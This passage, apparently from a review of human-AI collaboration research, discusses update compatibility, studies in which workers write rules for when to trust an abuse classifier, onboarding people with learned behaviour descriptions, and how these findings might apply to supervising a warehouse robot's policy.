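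That measure can be misleadingly high when failures are rare. Suppose retraining cuts the warehouse robot's failures from 1,000 to 500 in 100,000 episodes, but 300 of the 500 occur where the old policy succeeded. Compatibility is 98,700 ÷ 99,000, or 99.7%, yet 60% of the new policy's failures happen where experienced operators expect success.

### Writing rules for when to trust a model

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to write rules for a model that detects abusive comments. Each rule was a word. If a comment contained the word and the model classified it as abusive, the system would report it. The workers did not have the correct labels, so they had to search for a word, read the comments and judge how well the model did.

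Half of the workers wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data. The other half worked with comments from Reddit, where the model was much less accurate. The researchers divided each half into four groups of 30:

- One group saw the model's classification of each comment.
- Another group also saw the words behind each classification.
- A third group had all of this and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often.
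- The last group worked without the model, and its rules reported every comment that contained the word.

The main results concern precision, the share of reported comments that really were abusive.

| Comparison | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Model with rules, compared with the model alone | Higher precision | Higher precision |
| Model with rules, compared with word rules alone | Higher precision | No improvement, and lower precision in the group with the word list |
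| Explanations, compared with classifications only | No significant difference | Lower precision with the word list |

The last two Reddit results for the word list refer to the precision of each worker's rules as a set. When the researchers averaged the precision of the individual rules instead, they found no significant differences between the four Reddit groups.

So people with no special training could find conditions under which a model was more reliable. But on unfamiliar data, they would have done just as well by ignoring the model and reporting every comment that contained their chosen words. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.1 in precision, so the study may have missed smaller effects of the explanations.

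The word list helped people write rules faster, but not better ones. Lai and colleagues suspect that it led workers to choose common words that were poor signs of abuse on Reddit, and give one swear word as an example. However, 58.6% of the workers with the list chose that word for Reddit, the same share as among those who saw only the classifications, so other words on the list must account for the difference between these two groups.

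For a robot, the corresponding rule would describe where it may work without supervision. Such a rule is harder to write because nobody can tell from a load and a floor whether the robot will succeed, whereas a worker can judge a comment's classification by reading the comment. The study also did not penalize workers for abusive comments that their rules missed.

### Teaching people the rules

Developers can also turn what they learn in testing into short statements for users, which *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls behavior descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, teach people such statements before they start working with an AI. Their method looks for groups of similar cases where people should change how they use the AI. A language model then describes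 each group in plain English. They found that this training can make human-AI teams more accurate in user studies on detecting objects in images and answering questions.

Mozannar and colleagues choose their rules based on people's mistakes as well as the AI's, whereas an ordinary failure tree is built only from the AI's. If warehouse operators already take over whenever a heavy load meets a wet floor, teaching them that rule changes nothing, however high its recall. They would gain more from a rule about failures they don't expect, or about safe situations where they take over needlessly.

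### From single answers to policies that act over time

The experiments by Johnson, Bansal, Lai, Mozannar and their colleagues all deal with separate answers, such as whether a photograph contains a train. Their findings about interpretation probably carry over best to policies. An engineer who watches 20 recordings of crashes can find a pattern that fits all of them and still be wrong about the policy, as Johnson's participants were with photographs.

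The results about overruling an AI are harder to apply to robots. In Bansal's game, the worker could always replace the recommendation with the right answer. An operator who takes over a moving robot may act too late or make a mistake of their own. The operator also has to notice when the rule's conditions hold as the situation changes.

One study, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), did use agents that act over time. People played a combat game with AI agents that had failures built into them. For example, an agent might stop attacking and instead move toward the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the failures better got better results, partly because they made better choices about when to use the agents.

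Players could also prevent a failure while the agent was active, for example by drawing enemies out of the bottom left quadrant with their own units. Users of a classifier seldom have this option, but a warehouse operator could split a heavy load or dry the floor. This evidence is limited because the built-in failures followed exact rules, unlike most failures of a learned policy. Better players may also have understood the agents more easily.

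As late as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect human-AI teams.

Researchers could test failure rules for policies more directly by giving one group of operators the rule and another group a random selection of recorded failures, then showing both groups the starting conditions of new episodes. The operators would estimate the robot's chance of failing in each episode, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the outcomes. Since only 1% of ordinary episodes fail, the researchers would need to add extra failures, including some that the rule misses, and weight the results to account for them.

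The estimates for unflagged episodes would be especially informative. Operators with the rule are right to be somewhat more confident about these episodes, because the failure rate is 0.4% instead of 1%. If they estimate a zero chance of failure, the rule has made them overconfident.
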